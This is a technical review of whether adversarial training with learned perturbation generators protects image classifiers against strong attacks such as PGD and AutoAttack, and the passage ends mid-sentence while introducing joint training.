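# Does adversarial training with fast, learned perturbations protect against strong attacks?

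## Adversarial training, its cost, and how robustness is measured

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture a label, such as "horse" or "truck", based on its pixel values. A classifier that does very well on ordinary pictures can still fail on adversarial examples, which are pictures altered on purpose to make it fail. The alterations stay within a set limit and are too small for a person to notice. The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples made against its own current weights. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes it as the most widely used strategy. It is slow because every training step includes a search for harmful changes. By 2018 several groups had begun to skip the search by training a second network to output the harmful change directly. A classifier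 trained this way may resist only the changes that second network produces, rather than attacks in general.

The standard illustration of an adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a photograph of a panda from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and shifted each pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. This changed the classifier GoogLeNet's label from "panda" to "gibbon", according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019).

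Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that such small changes are enough because their effects add up. Suppose part of a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, with n weights of average size m. If an attacker moves every input by ε in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum grows by εmn. Each pixel still changes by only ε, but n is many thousands for a photograph, so many invisible changes add up to a large change in the output.

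The perturbation budget, written ε, is the limit on how much an attack may change an image. Researchers usually state it in the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value, which doesn't restrict how many pixels change. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) also lists the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, and the ℓ0 norm, the number of altered pixels. On CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the common ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

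The budget is an imperfect proxy for whether a person would still give an image the same label. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran a small study in which people labelled images that had fooled their best model. They estimated that about 10% of images attacked at this budget no longer fit their original label, so probably no classifier or person could get a perfect score on attacked CIFAR-10 images.

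### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training has a compact mathematical form. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, trained classifiers on a version of it with a one-step attacker. The form in general use comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,W(\theta, x, y)\,\big], \qquad W(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\delta\in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

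W is the worst-case loss on a single input x with correct label y. The loss L grows as the output of a classifier with weights θ moves away from y. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to x, and the set S contains every perturbation the attacker may use. With an ℓ∞ budget, S contains every δ with no entry larger than ε in absolute value. The max, called the inner maximisation, finds the δ in S that gives the highest loss. The expectation 𝔼 averages this worst-case loss over the data distribution 𝒟, and the outer min adjusts θ to make that average as small as possible.

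The formula is appealing because it covers every allowed perturbation. If the loss stays small even at the true maximum, no attack inside S can succeed. But finding the true maximum for a deep network takes too much computation, so every practical method substitutes something easier to compute.

The cheapest common substitute is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced with the panda:

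$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which the loss rises and how steeply. FGSM uses only the direction and moves each pixel value by the full budget in one step. For a linear model such as logistic regression, this is exactly the worst perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget. For a deep network, though, it is a guess, because the slope is measured at a single point and may be quite different a short distance away.

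Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the slope at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The search usually starts at a random point inside the budget. Each step has size α, and the projection Π moves the result back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. PGD-10, the ten-step version, typically uses a step size of 2/255 on CIFAR-10. Ten such steps could cover 20/255 in a straight line, well over twice the budget, so the search has room to change direction if the first one works poorly.

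### Where the time goes

For each batch, ordinary training updates a network's weights using one forward pass, which computes the loss, and one backward pass, which computes gradients. A gradient-based attack needs another pair of passes for every step, because computing the gradient with respect to the image also requires running the whole network. *Make Some Noise* (2022) gives a total of two pairs per batch for FGSM training, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives T + 1 pairs for training with T-step PGD.

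| Training method | Forward-backward pairs to find the perturbation | Pairs to update the weights | Total per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| PGD-10 | 10 | 1 | 11 |

By this count, PGD-10 training should take 5.5 times as long as FGSM training. Measured times are close to that. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), PGD-10 took 5.3 times as long as a single-step method that took 1.8% longer than FGSM. The gap is wider when PGD is compared with ordinary training. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) lists 780 minutes for ordinary training of a CIFAR-10 network and 5,418 minutes for training with seven-step PGD. That is about seven times as long, while the simple count predicts eight.

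The simple count treats all passes as equal, but they differ somewhat in compute. Bartoldson and his co-authors made a more detailed count for their own ten-step recipe. A backward pass for the weights takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so an ordinary update takes the equivalent of three. A backward pass for the image alone takes about as much as one forward pass, so each attack step is equivalent to two forward passes, and ten steps to twenty. Their recipe adds one more for the clean image and six for a loss that compares the outputs on clean and attacked images. The total is 27, nine times the compute of an ordinary update. By either count, the inner maximisation takes most of the compute.

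Here, a generator is a model trained to output perturbations. It replaces the search with a function, δ = G(x), that needs only one forward pass. *GENADA* (2026), an attack on time-series classifiers, trains a generator instead of running a separate gradient-based maximisation for each input. The hope is that many searches on similar inputs repeat much of the same work, and that a network can learn the repeated part once.

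Using a generator saves computation, but fewer than ten of the eleven forward-backward pairs, because the generator has to learn which perturbations hurt the classifier. Training it requires backpropagating the loss through the classifier and into the generator's weights. Doing this on every batch adds another forward-backward pair through the classifier, plus the generator's own passes, which brings the total somewhat above FGSM's two pairs. Updating the generator less often would save more, but the classifier keeps changing between updates, so the generator's perturbations would be fitted to an earlier version of it. Shafahi and colleagues (2019) also considered the approach problematic on complex data such as ImageNet, where a sufficiently expressive generator is hard to train.

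Single-step training is therefore the main competitor on speed. In *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), a form of PGD training took 7,027 seconds on CIFAR-10, and several refined single-step methods approached or exceeded its robustness in a third to a half of that time.

### What the attacker knows

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a specified attack. It depends heavily on the attack and on the attacker's access to the model.

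A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights, and can therefore compute gradients; FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks in their usual form. A black-box attacker has neither, but can send inputs to the model and observe its answers, or train a substitute model and attack that, since adversarial examples that fool the substitute often fool the target too. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and his co-authors trained in 2017 shows how much white-box access matters. It classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% under white-box PGD with seven steps and to 45.8% with twenty. When the seven-step attack was computed on an independently trained copy instead, the network's accuracy was 64.2%. When it was computed on a copy without adversarial training, accuracy was 86.0%, only 1.3 percentage points below the clean figure.

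An attacker designs an adaptive attack using knowledge of the particular defence it faces. White-box access makes this easier, but a standard attack with white-box access is not adaptive unless the attacker has considered why the defence might stop it and changed it accordingly. Against a classifier trained with a generator, for instance, an attacker could train a new generator on the classifier's final weights or change the loss that PGD maximises.

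Adaptive attacks are needed largely because of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients no longer lead to adversarial examples that still exist. An attack that relies on those gradients then fails, so the measured robust accuracy is too high.

### AutoAttack

Testers used to choose their own attacks and settings, and a badly tuned attack makes a defence look more robust than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

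Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, a modified PGD. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and its success depends heavily on what that size is. Auto-PGD starts with large steps and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss found so far has stopped rising, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point it has found.

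One version of Auto-PGD maximises the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for classifiers. Croce and Hein kept it because it is widely used and worked best on defences that contain randomness. However, multiplying all of a classifier's logits (the raw scores it turns into probabilities) by a large constant pushes the winning probability towards 1 without changing any decision. The gradient of the cross-entropy then shrinks until computer arithmetic rounds it to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. On one published CIFAR-10 model, dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make PGD work again.

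The other version of Auto-PGD climbs a loss built to be immune to this, the difference of logits ratio:

$$\text{DLR}(x,y) = \frac{\max_{i\neq y} z_i \;-\; z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The numerator is the logit of the strongest wrong class minus that of the correct class, z_y, so it turns positive once the attack succeeds. The denominator is the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by a constant, or adding one to them, doesn't change the ratio. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets each of the nine most likely wrong classes in turn, which Croce and Hein found stronger on nearly all CIFAR-10 models.

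The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, whereas the two PGD versions look for the highest loss within a fixed perturbation limit. FAB uses gradients, but it had worked on some models whose gradients were masked. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, based only on the classifier's output scores, with up to 5,000 queries per image. It is included for models whose gradients are useless to the other three attacks. Combining the attacks matters because each can fail badly alone. On one defence, FAB found no adversarial examples and left accuracy at 79.28%, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%.

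AutoAttack has since become the default benchmark, as *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) notes, and its score is the main figure on the RobustBench leaderboard. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) and some other works call that score "adversarial accuracy". On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a network from Mądry and his co-authors scored 44.04% under AutoAttack in 2020. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% in 2024, with 300 million synthetic training images and far more computing. The PGD training in *FastAT Benchmark*, done at a modest scale in 2026, reached 50.49%.

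Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimal test, not as the strongest possible attack. Its fixed settings make scores comparable across papers, but they also mean that it isn't tailored to any particular defence. A defence that scores low against AutoAttack is therefore weak, but an adaptive attack might still lower the score of one that does well.

### Other jobs for generative models

Papers on robustness use generative models in several ways. Many start from the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces artificial images and another tries to tell them from real ones. The shared vocabulary can be confusing, because "adversarial" in this name refers to the contest between the two networks, not to small perturbations.

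One use of a generative model is to supply extra training images. In *Rob-GAN*, Liu and Hsieh (2018) trained a classifier on real and artificial images together, and in their experiments accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a strong attack rose from 29.6% to 36.4%. They distinguished "fake" images, which a network produces from scratch, from "adversarial" images, which are real ones with a perturbation. The synthetic images behind the 74% result of 2024 served the same purpose. PGD still does the inner maximisation in both cases, so this use of a generative model saves none of the computation in the table above.

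GANs can also clean inputs at test time. *Defense-GAN* (2018), by Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, trains a GAN on unperturbed images. For each new input, gradient descent searches for the closest image the GAN can generate, and the classifier receives that image instead of the original. The classifier itself doesn't need to change. Samangouei and colleagues considered it an advantage that this search makes gradient-based attacks hard to carry out. But that difficulty can also be a sign of gradient masking, where adversarial examples still exist even though they are hard to compute.

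During training, the generator adds small perturbations to real images. Once training ends, the classifier runs without it.

### High accuracy against one attack, low against another

R_A denotes a classifier's robust accuracy under attack A. A real attacker may use any method, so every reported R_A is an upper bound on accuracy against the best possible attack, and the bound is loose when A is weak.

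Training with a generator G directly raises R_G. G may find perturbations close to the worst ones, so that the classifier learns to withstand them and robust accuracy under AutoAttack should rise too. Or G may produce a narrow range of perturbations that the classifier learns to recognise. R_G is high in both cases. As a precedent for the second, Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM with a large budget fitted its restricted set of perturbations and had no robustness to PGD, a failure related to what later work calls catastrophic overfitting.

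Testing whether learned perturbations protect a classifier requires comparing the trained classifier's R_G with its robust accuracy under AutoAttack or an adaptive attack, using the same data and perturbation budget. Ideally, the comparison also includes a PGD-trained classifier of the same size. If R_G is high but accuracy under the stronger attack is low, training has given the classifier little protection beyond resistance to its own generator.

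## What training against an approximate attacker can guarantee

Adversarial training aims at a small worst-case loss, but the loss it computes comes from whatever attacker does the inner maximisation. That attacker returns one allowed perturbation per image, and the loss at one allowed perturbation can't exceed the maximum over all of them. For a generator G,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,\,x+G(x),\,y)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

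Training reduces the loss on the generator's perturbations, which is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss that the guarantee depends on. If the loss on the generator's perturbations is 0.1, the worst-case loss could be any value from 0.1 upwards. In the extreme case, the generator outputs no perturbation at all. The bound still holds, but reducing the loss to zero is then just ordinary training.

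*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) calls the right side the true adversarial risk, the left side the surrogate adversarial risk, and the difference between them the model's obscurity to that attacker. Obscurity is large when the attacker misses many adversarial examples. Ordinary test loss is an unbiased estimate, so it becomes more accurate with more test images, but more images don't remove the surrogate risk's downward bias.

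Nobody can compute obscurity exactly because it depends on the true risk, but a stronger attacker gives a lower bound on it. One defence that Uesato and colleagues tested cleaned each image with an autoencoder before classifying it. On ImageNet, it kept 75% accuracy against adversarial examples computed for the undefended classifier. PGD run through the autoencoder and classifier together reduced that to 0%. A PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network kept 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under a gradient-free search, which succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. Both attacks could have missed the same adversarial examples, but AutoAttack's result on a network from Mądry and his co-authors also suggests that PGD overestimates accuracy by a few points rather than dozens.

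The training loss is a poor indicator of how robust a network is. In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) trained CIFAR-10 networks with PGD at several step sizes. The networks differed in robustness, but their losses on the adversarial examples they were trained on had almost the same distribution.

A smaller mismatch is that high loss doesn't always mean a wrong label. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) constructs a three-class network for which the perturbation with the highest loss leaves the label correct. Suppose the first class is correct, and one perturbation gives the three classes probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, while another gives 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability, so the losses are 0.92 and 0.80, but only the second perturbation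 changes the label. A low enough worst-case loss still guarantees that no allowed perturbation can change an image's label. If that loss is below ln 2, about 0.69, the correct class always has more than half the probability.

### Where a generator falls short

Training a generator to do the inner maximisation is amortised optimisation, in which a model learns to predict the solutions to many similar problems. Amos (2022) notes in *Tutorial on amortized optimization* that such methods can be many orders of magnitude faster than solving each problem separately. Adversarial training has one such problem for each image, but every update to the classifier changes all of them.

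Write J(θ, φ) for the average loss of a classifier with weights θ under a generator with weights φ, and J*(θ) for the true worst-case average. Let φ*(θ) be the best generator weights against θ, and let θ′ be the earlier version of the classifier on which the generator last trained. The gap then splits into three parts:

$$J^*(\theta)-J(\theta,\phi)=\underbrace{J^*(\theta)-J(\theta,\phi^*(\theta))}_{\text{representation}}+\underbrace{J(\theta,\phi^*(\theta))-J(\theta,\phi^*(\theta'))}_{\text{lag}}+\underbrace{J(\theta,\phi^*(\theta'))-J(\theta,\phi)}_{\text{training}}$$

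The representation gap remains even if the generator is trained perfectly. The network may be too small to express the best perturbations, or its input may lack the information needed to choose them. The generator also uses the same weights for every image, whereas a search can optimize the perturbation for each image separately. A larger generator or a more informative input can narrow the gap.

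Lag arises because the classifier has changed since the generator last trained. It is zero if θ′ equals θ, and it can't be negative, because φ*(θ) is by definition the best choice against the current classifier. The training gap arises because the generator hasn't yet reached its best weights even for θ′. It can be negative, since an undertrained generator may happen to do well against the new classifier.

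PGD can stop too early or at a local maximum, but it has no representation gap or lag, because it can output any allowed perturbation and starts afresh from the current classifier on every batch. A generator trained to copy such a search would inherit its weakness. For instance, *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) follows gradient ascent within the ℓ∞ budget until it converges, and proves that the resulting point satisfies the conditions for a local maximum, which may not be the global maximum.

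### Danskin's theorem

Even if the attacker always finds the worst perturbation, training to lower the loss at that perturbation may not lower the worst-case loss, because changing the weights can make a different perturbation the worst one. Mądry and colleagues justified the training step with a theorem that J. M. Danskin published in 1967.

Let W(θ) be the worst-case loss on one image and S*(θ) the set of perturbations that attain it. Suppose that the allowed set is compact (closed and bounded, as the ℓ∞ budget is) and that the gradient of L with respect to the weights exists and is continuous. If the weights move in direction h, the worst-case loss changes at the rate

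$$W'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)} h^{\top}\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

If only one perturbation δ* attains the maximum, the gradient of W is the gradient of L with δ* held fixed. An ordinary training step on the worst adversarial example then lowers the worst-case loss, provided the step is small enough and the gradient isn't zero.

Mądry and colleagues went further and claimed this for any exact maximiser, even when several tie. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample. Mądry and colleagues had shown that W rises along the gradient and concluded that it falls in the opposite direction. This follows for a smooth function, but W can have a kink where two perturbations tie.

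Suppose two perturbations tie for the highest loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to two weights is (2, 1) at the first perturbation and (−1, 1) at the second. Training on the first moves the weights along (−2, −1). This lowers the loss at the first perturbation, but the loss at the second changes at a rate of (−1)(−2) + (1)(−1) = 1, so the larger of the two losses rises, however small the step. A step along (0, −1) would have lowered both.

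*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) attributes the flaw to relying on a single adversarial example, since reducing sensitivity to one may not reduce it to the others. Latorre and colleagues proposed a method that uses several examples to look for a better direction. But they reported that PGD training performed better on networks with two standard components, ReLU units and batch normalisation, and that current theory couldn't explain why. Their counterexample invalidates a proof but doesn't show that PGD training fails.

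Ties do less harm when the loss is convex in the weights, though the losses of deep networks aren't. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses a version of the theorem for the convex case. There, the gradient at any exact maximiser is a subgradient, which is the slope of a plane that touches the worst-case loss and never rises above it. A step against a subgradient can raise the loss, but a small enough one still brings the weights closer to the best ones.

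All of this assumes an exact maximiser. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that Danskin's theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply to PGD, although training with PGD seems to work in practice against the kind of perturbation it uses. For local maxima, Mądry and colleagues restrict the allowed set to a smaller region in which the local maximum is the highest point, and apply the theorem there. But a generator's output may not be even a local maximum, so the region may have to shrink to that single perturbation. In that case, the theorem guarantees only that training on that perturbation lowers the loss there.

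A bad inner solution can also stop learning altogether. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example with one weight θ and one data point at 0. The attacker may move the input x′ anywhere between −1 and 1, and the loss is max(θx′, 0)². At θ = 1, the worst input is x′ = 1, where the loss is 1 and gradient descent moves θ towards zero. But the gradient with respect to the input is zero at x′ = 0, so a gradient search that starts from the clean point never moves. The gradient with respect to θ is also zero there, so training stops.

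### How accurate the inner solution must be

Wang and colleagues proposed a measure of how far an attack is from finished. For a perturbed image x̂ it is

$$c(\hat{x})=\max_{x'\in x+\mathcal{S}}\,(x'-\hat{x})^{\top}\nabla_x L(\theta,\hat{x},y)=\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1-(\hat{x}-x)^{\top}\nabla_x L$$

The value c is how much more the loss would rise if it kept its current slope all the way to the best allowed point. It is zero when the slope is zero, or when every pixel has already moved by the full budget in the direction of the gradient's sign. On a PGD-trained network, attacked images with lower values of c had higher losses and fooled the classifier more often.

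Their convergence theorem requires c ≤ τ for the inner solutions, where τ is a fixed tolerance. It also makes three assumptions: the loss has gradients that change smoothly, the random noise in the training gradients has bounded variance, and the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation. Strong concavity means that the loss curves downwards everywhere within the budget, at a rate of at least μ, so that it has a single peak. After T training steps with a suitable step size,

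$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla J^*(\theta_t)\|^2\;\le\;\frac{C}{\sqrt{T}}+\frac{2\,\ell^2\,\tau}{\mu}$$

Here C collects the constants that don't depend on T or τ, and ℓ bounds how fast the weight gradient changes as the image changes. More training shrinks the C/√T term, but the other term is an error floor that only better inner solutions can lower. Halving τ halves it. Two results from 2020 have a similar form. *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* has a separate error term for an attacker that stops after finitely many steps, and *Amata*, whose proof largely follows Wang and colleagues, requires inner solutions close enough to the maxima.

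The bound limits the slope of the true worst-case loss but not the loss itself, so training can settle at a point where the slope is small and the classifier is useless. Mądry and colleagues saw a practical version of this in 2017, when small networks trained against PGD ended up giving every image the same label.

Strong concavity is a demanding assumption, and Wang and colleagues describe the inner problem as generally non-concave. The assumption rules out ties for the maximum, so the counterexample of Latorre and colleagues doesn't contradict the theorem. It also rules out the one-weight example above, which shows that without concavity an attack can be useless despite a perfect value of c. In that example, c is exactly zero at x′ = 0, although the loss there is 0 and the maximum is 1.

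In principle the theorem could cover a generator, since it depends only on the quality of the perturbation, however an attacker produced it. But a generator trains on average loss, which puts no limit on c for any particular image. Checking c requires computing a gradient at the generator's output, which takes about as much computation as one step of PGD.

A weak attacker early in training may be harmless. When Wang and colleagues replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs, the final network was more robust. Gradually strengthening the attacks during training raised a large CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under 20-step PGD by 2.9 percentage points, to 48.7%. A generator that starts out poor could therefore be good enough, as long as it produces strong perturbations towards the end.

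### A minimum at which the attack fails

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, examined what happens when a single FGSM step replaces the inner maximum. For a sufficiently expressive family of classifiers, the new objective has at least two very different global minima. At one of them, no allowed perturbation causes a high loss. At the other, which they call degenerate, harmful perturbations exist but FGSM doesn't find them. *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) writes the degenerate case as

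$$L(\theta,\,x_{\text{FGSM}},\,y)\;\ll\;\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

Both minima give the same training loss, so minimizing that loss does not favor the robust one. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against FGSM, and its accuracy was 95.1% under FGSM but 0.0% under seven-step PGD.

Tramèr and colleagues found that training a classifier on FGSM perturbations had made the attack itself weaker, rather than simply teaching the classifier what those perturbations look like. When they ran single-step attacks on their trained models, even undefended models easily classified the resulting images. FGSM depends entirely on the gradient at the clean image, so a classifier can defeat it by changing that gradient without correcting its errors elsewhere.

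A classifier can memorise a fixed generator's perturbations, because the generator doesn't adapt to the classifier. A generator that keeps training is harder to defeat, since it can adjust after the classifier changes. A degenerate solution can still survive this adjustment if the harmful perturbations lie outside what the generator can represent. It can also survive through gradient masking, because the generator learns through the classifier's gradients and can't learn anything useful if they are uninformative.

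### A generator that lags behind

A small example isolates the effect of lag. A linear classifier computes a score from two input values, and a positive score means the correct label. With weights (2, 2) and input (0.15, 0), the clean score, or margin, is 0.3. The budget ε lets each input value change by at most 0.1. A generator that always outputs (−0.1, −0.1) lowers the score by 0.4, to −0.1, so the classifier gets the label wrong.

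If the classifier changes its weights to (2, −2), the clean score is still 0.3, but the same generator output now lowers it by 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. The classifier looks safe, but the best attack is now (−0.1, 0.1), which still lowers the score by 0.4. Once the generator learns to produce this attack, the classifier can avoid it by going back to its old weights.

| Event | Weights | Generator output | Score under generator | Score under best attack |
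|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (2, 2) | (−0.1, −0.1) | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Classifier adapts | (2, −2) | (−0.1, −0.1) | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Generator adapts | (2, −2) | (−0.1, 0.1) | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Classifier adapts | (2, 2) | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Generator adapts | (2, 2) | (−0.1, −0.1) | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The last row repeats the first. The score under the generator keeps recovering, while the score under the best attack never improves.

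The weights (2, 0) are a robust solution, since the best attack lowers the score by only 0.2, leaving 0.1. Training against the exact worst case would find them, because the second weight adds nothing to the clean score and only makes the attack stronger. Training against a stale generator pushes the second weight from 2 past 0 to −2, because the generator hasn't been updated to match the new weights.

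Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020) argue more generally, in *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, that the gradient computed at a poor adversarial example may have a negative inner product with the gradient at the best one, so that the update moves the weights in the wrong direction. This happens in the second row of the table. If the loss is minus the score, its gradient with respect to the weights is (−0.05, 0.1) under the stale output and (−0.05, −0.1) under the best attack, and the inner product of the two is 0.0025 − 0.01 = −0.0075.

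To show that such updates can go round in circles, Jiang and colleagues use the problem

$$\min_x\max_y\;xy$$

The variables x and y start at (1, 0) and take gradient steps of size 0.0001, x downhill and y uphill. If both move at once, each step multiplies their distance from the equilibrium at (0, 0) by √(1 + 0.0001²), so the path spirals outwards by about 0.03% per lap of roughly 62,800 steps. Jiang and colleagues describe the path as a circle of radius 1, which is slightly inaccurate, but their conclusion that it never reaches the equilibrium still holds.

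The linear example contains the same problem, with x as the second weight and y as minus the generator's second output, now limited to 0.1 in size. If the first weight is held at 2 and both sides learn at the same rate in very small steps, the second weight settles into a swing between −0.1 and 0.1. The best attack then leaves a score of at least 0.09, so the classifier stays robust even though the cycle continues. If the generator learns r times as fast as the classifier, the swing reaches 0.1/√r on either side. The classifier becomes vulnerable only when the swing exceeds 1, which requires a generator more than 100 times slower than the classifier. The full swing to 2 requires one 400 times slower. These ratios depend on the numbers in the example and don't transfer to deep networks, but they show that the harm from a cycle depends on how far the generator lags behind the classifier.

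Jiang and colleagues direct the argument at hand-designed attackers such as PGD, where it is less convincing. PGD can give a wrong direction if it stops at a poor local maximum, but it doesn't carry an old answer from one batch to the next, and the circle in the example depends on that carry-over. If y could range from −1 to 1 and an attacker solved for it exactly each time, the worst-case loss would be |x|, and gradient descent would bring x to within about one step of zero. A generator's weights do carry over, so the example describes generator training better than the method it is meant to criticise. Jiang and colleagues also say that wrong directions arise often, but they don't count them. Mądry and colleagues found in 2017 that the loss under PGD fell steadily during training, and that 100,000 random restarts on an image reached very similar losses. Those losses are only lower bounds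 on the worst-case loss, but they show no sign of frequent wrong directions.

### What the generator receives as input

So far the generator has produced the same perturbation every time. If we add an image from the other class at (−0.15, 0), it is classified correctly when its score is negative. At weights (2, 2), the best attack on this image is (0.1, 0.1), the opposite of the best attack on the first image, so a generator that applies the same perturbation to both can't push both toward misclassification.

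A generator that receives the image can treat the two differently, which closes the representation gap in this example, but the lag remains. The image contains no information about the classifier's weights, so when these change from (2, 2) to (2, −2), the generator's output stays the same until it has trained again. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) includes such a generator and a variant that also receives random noise, which lets it produce many perturbations for the same image. The classifier then trains against more perturbations, but the noise contains no information about the weights either. The paper's theorem still assumes that training solves the inner problem to its global maximum before each update.

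Giving the generator the gradient of the loss with respect to the image has a larger effect. FGSM is the best attack on a linear classifier, whatever its weights. A generator that has learned the FGSM rule needs no retraining when the classifier changes, because the gradient it receives changes immediately. In the example, every update then pushes the second weight towards zero, and the cycle disappears. This requires an extra forward and backward pass through the classifier. Jiang and colleagues tried both designs, and only their generators that received the gradient produced classifiers that withstood PGD.

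In a deep network the degenerate minimum returns, because a classifier can make the gradient at the clean image misleading. Unlike FGSM, a generator can learn to correct a distortion that is consistent across images. But if the gradient becomes uninformative, the generator must rely on the image alone, and the lag returns. Jiang and colleagues also built a two-step version that computes a second gradient at the perturbed image. This gives the generator information from a second point, but it requires another pass through the classifier and so loses some of the time savings the generator was meant to provide.

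## Generators that work without the classifier's gradient

The simplest generators take only an image, a class label or random noise as input, and need the classifier's gradient only during their own training. Researchers first used these generators to attack classifiers that were already trained, and later trained classifiers alongside them.

### AdvGAN and NAG

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, trained a generator called AdvGAN to turn an image into a perturbation. The classifier under attack stays frozen while the generator minimises

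$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}$$

L_adv is small when the classifier gives the perturbed image the wrong label the attacker wants. L_GAN comes from another network trained to distinguish perturbed images from real ones, which pushes the generator towards natural-looking changes. L_hinge penalises perturbations whose ℓ2 norm exceeds a chosen bound, and α and β weight L_GAN and L_hinge. The trained generator made 1,000 adversarial examples in under 0.01 seconds. FGSM took 0.06 seconds, and an attack that optimises each image separately took more than three hours.

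AdvGAN succeeded 99.3% of the time against an undefended CIFAR-10 network. Against adversarially trained networks, it succeeded only 5.6% to 18.7% of the time on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 13.9% to 29.5% of the time on CIFAR-10. These low rates partly reflect an attacker who didn't know about the defence, because Xiao and colleagues computed the adversarial images against undefended versions of the same networks. AdvGAN still did better than FGSM and the slow optimisation attack in 14 of 15 comparisons. Xiao and colleagues also used white-box access to attack a public MNIST network from Mądry and his co-authors. AdvGAN was the stronger attack there, lowering the network's accuracy to 88.93%, compared with 93.66% for PGD.

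*AdvGAN++* (Mangla, Jandial and colleagues, 2019) gives the generator features from the classifier's last convolutional layer, plus random noise, instead of the input image. Success rates against adversarially trained networks rose to between 20.0% and 43.2%, again with examples computed on undefended networks. The paper's table swaps two of AdvGAN's figures for each network, but AdvGAN++ scores higher in either order.

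A generator can also work without taking the image as input. In *NAG*, Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017) trained one to turn ten random numbers into a perturbation that should fool a classifier on almost any image. The perturbation could change each pixel value by at most 10 out of 255. One term of the generator's loss lowers the classifier's confidence in its original label. The other, the diversity term, pushes apart the classifier's outputs for the same image under two different perturbations, so that the generator doesn't produce just one pattern. On seven undefended ImageNet classifiers, the perturbations changed between 77.6% and 96.4% of predictions on average. On one network, raising the weight of the diversity term from 0.1 to 10 reduced this rate from 89.0% to 76.3%.

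Both Xiao and colleagues and Mopuri and colleagues suggested adversarial training as a use for their generators, but left it to others to try.

### Training both networks together

In adversarial training the classifier can't stay frozen, so the two networks take turns. Let g be the generator network, φ its weights and u its input, which may be the image, the label or noise. The perturbed image is usually

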